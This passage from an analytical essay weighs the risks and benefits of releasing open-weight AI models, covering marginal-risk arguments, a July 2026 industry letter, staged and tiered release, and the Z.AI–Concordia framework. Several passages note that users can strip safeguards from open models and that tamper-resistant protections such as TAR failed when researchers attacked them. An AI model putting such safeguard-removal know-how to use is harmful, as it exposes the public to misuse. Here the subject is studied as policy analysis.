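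The companies' reasoning has some merit, because strict safeguards on one more model may achieve little if a dangerous ability is already free to download. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and they note that some risks grow with the number of users. A chatbot that worsens its users' mental health does more damage if more people use it, whatever its competitors do. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

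They add that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they apply a stricter principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. Because this principle allows no increase in risk, small increases can't build up.

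*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and dismisses the concept as an excuse for building dangerous systems. The arithmetic can produce strange results. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The first two bring the overall chance to 75%, and the third raises it to 87.5%. The third developer's marginal risk is only 12.5 points, although it is as careless as the first. This is a good objection to using marginal risk to judge who is behaving responsibly. But the formula only predicts what one release will change, and the objection to using it for that is weaker.

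### What the benefits of openness amount to

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't give a way to weigh risks against benefits. The benefits are also hard to measure in the same units as the risks, since nobody knows how many customised models for schools would make up for a slightly higher chance of a pandemic.

Safety research is the best-documented benefit. Most of the experiments on fine-tuning and unlearning required weights that the researchers could alter and inspect. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which stops others from repeating earlier studies. Safety filters can also hinder research, as they did for one team that needed a model without them to simulate how people behave, including the toxic things they write. But researchers also need the training data to find out whether a model has exaggerated a bias in it, and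 few developers publish that data.

A developer could give researchers access without releasing the weights to everyone. This would keep much of the benefit of open release, but the developer would decide which researchers could scrutinize the model.

Openness also allows people to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, which its makers adapted to the language and culture of Taiwan. A developer elsewhere may see little profit in such work, but open weights let others do it. The evidence is mostly examples, so it is hard to say how many people have benefited.

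Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers, so patients' records or customers' accounts never have to reach an AI company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that open models can also be used in places without a reliable internet connection. The privacy benefit is hard to separate from the risk of misuse, because the developer also can't see what a criminal asks a model running on the criminal's own computer.

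The savings can be large. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices (3.3 million chip-hours at $1.80 each). Small companies and attackers alike avoid this expense when they download a model, and pay only to adapt and run it. Open models can also cost less to run, as AISI found when it compared open and closed models on its simulated network, although the cheapest model was also the least capable.

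Releasing weights allows wider scrutiny. Because TAR's designers had published their models, other researchers could discover that its protection depended on details such as the format of the questions. A 2023 index cited by Kapoor and colleagues also found that major open developers tended to be more transparent than closed ones. But the survey by Casper and colleagues showed that developers who release weights do not always document their safety work.

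The argument about concentration of power is partly about who decides what a model may say. The developer of a closed model decides this for all its users, while anyone who builds on an open model can choose differently. The argument is also that people who depend on the same few models share those models' flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that left a very large number of computers vulnerable because so many used the same designs. Open models only partly solve these problems. Thousands of companies that build on the same popular open model would still share its flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce a few firms' control over advanced chips.

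There is little direct evidence of how much these benefits are worth, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) relies on related figures. Researchers in one study expected open-source software to contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, and GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. These figures suggest the benefits may be substantial, but open-source software is a different product with a much longer history, and a count of projects doesn't measure how useful they are.

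NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks, which advocates on both sides tend to forget. If a nearly identical open model already exists, a new one adds little risk and little benefit. A much more capable model might add a great deal of both. The case for open release is therefore strongest when a model does something useful that no other open model can, without being much more dangerous. A small model that works well in a neglected language is a good candidate.

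### The industry letter of July 2026

The chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*).

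According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and can hardly trace modified versions. They mainly replied that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people can find and repair flaws in open ones.

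The argument about defence is strongest for software. A security team can run an open model on its own code and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, and many small organisations cannot afford the best closed models. The argument is weaker for biology, because human bodies cannot be updated to remove a vulnerability. The 2026 Report mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Even in software, the argument supports giving good models to defenders, but not necessarily to everybody. The signatories could fairly reply that any system for vetting defenders would exclude many of the small organisations that most need help.

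Anthropic has been the clearest public sceptic in the industry, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update their weights. The letter concedes most of this but disputes that the loss of control is a reason for restrictions now.

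Both sides have commercial interests. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the absent companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI then signed too, and Xinhua reported a total of 32 signatories. OpenAI sells closed models but has also released open ones, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side.

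### The case for American leadership in safer open models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can often remove safeguards and that developers cannot recall a released model. But most of the capable open models are Chinese, and Hedlin argues that an American ban would leave the world market to Chinese models. Closed American models could not replace them, because many users want a cheap model that they can change and run themselves. Hedlin also thinks that the American and Chinese governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had advanced open models, since an American proposal might otherwise look like an attempt to cripple a rival industry.

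Hedlin suggests that the US government promise to pay developers who produce open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and he thinks the sum needs to be tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that some agencies prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and that closed developers sell the right to train open models on their outputs.

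The proposal depends on safeguards that do not yet exist. Hedlin thinks the United States is better able to develop ways to remove dangerous abilities and build protections that users cannot easily strip out. So far, most such protections have failed when other researchers attacked them. A large payment might speed up the research, but the government would need a reliable way to test whether a safeguard worked, or it would pay for models that only appear safe.

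A safer American model would not remove the less safe ones. An attacker can choose whichever model refuses least, so deliberate misuse depends more on the least safe capable model than on the average one. American leadership could do more to reduce accidental harm, because ordinary companies would have a good model that is less likely to lose its safeguards by mistake. It might also spread safer methods to Chinese developers, which Hedlin compares to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

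### Staged and tiered release

A developer also has options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. In a staged release, it gives more people access to the same model over time. In a tiered system, more capable models face stricter requirements.

Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, and Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. The account comes from Z.AI itself and does not show whether the early testing changed anything.

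Time limits how far a developer can stage a release. According to research quoted by NTIA, studies of a model's social effects take weeks, months and sometimes years. Leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months on many tests, so another developer might release a similar model before a long study ended. NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway", and a shorter runway leaves less time for staged release.

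Another option is to give the weights only to approved users, but this is hard to enforce. Meta restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, but they leaked online in March 2023. A developer keeps much more control if it lets outsiders study the model on its own servers, though some research needs fuller access than this usually allows.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They object that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel apply this argument to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which OpenAI concluded was no more dangerous than existing models. They call that comparison sensible on its face but based on a "moving target", because existing models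 keep improving and OpenAI made the judgement without outside oversight.

Özcan and colleagues' proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a release is safe enough. NTIA instead wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted anything. In 2024 it found that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future, so it recommended monitoring. When the evidence is this incomplete, decisions probably depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the evidence itself.

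### Restricting the most capable models

Some researchers would set a firm limit on which models can be released. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but calls it irresponsible to release a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with expert knowledge of virology, which might help untrained people make a catastrophic biological weapon. It also opposes any promise to release future models regardless of the risks.

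A firm limit avoids the moving baseline. In the invented example, a fixed ceiling of 125 incidents a year would stop the fifth release, however little risk it added beyond the fourth. A firm limit also suits extreme risks, where one mistake could outweigh the benefits of every earlier release.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached the limit, because test scores can be too high or too low, as the gpt-oss tests showed. A developer can later release a safe model it withheld, but it can't recall a dangerous one once its weights are public, which is a reason to set the limit lower for open models than for closed ones.

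A national restriction also cannot stop releases in other countries. NTIA warned that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement, burden open developers and raise constitutional questions in the United States. If a developer in another country releases an equally capable model a month later, the restriction only delays access to those capabilities by a month. The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, but it is much less valuable than preventing the harm.

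The industry letter opposes premature restrictions, and *Superintelligence Strategy* would withhold only models capable of mass destruction. Someone could hold both positions, so the disagreement is smaller than the public argument suggests. The positions would conflict over a particular model if people could not agree whether it was capable of mass destruction, or who should decide.

### A framework written with an open-model developer

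*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* combines several of these approaches. Z.AI wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers only open models near the current frontier, so that small and less capable ones do not face unnecessary rules.

Under the framework, developers should consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do if someone tampered with its weights, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending on how strong defences such as DNA order screening are at the time. Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

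| Zone | Risk, including from altered versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

This is stricter than a simple comparison with earlier models because the red zone depends on fixed limits in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. The framework also warns that small increases can add up, and it tells developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change.

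The framework's section on marginal risk bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities will move from the middle group to the lightest one, even though it is no safer. Society may have adapted by then, but the framework reduces the testing whether or not it has.

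The framework also doesn't define how far behind a model must be to count as "well below." Most leading open models lag by a few months, which could be classed as either near parity or well below. Developers would have to decide for themselves, and one that wants to publish its weights has a reason to choose the interpretation that requires less testing.
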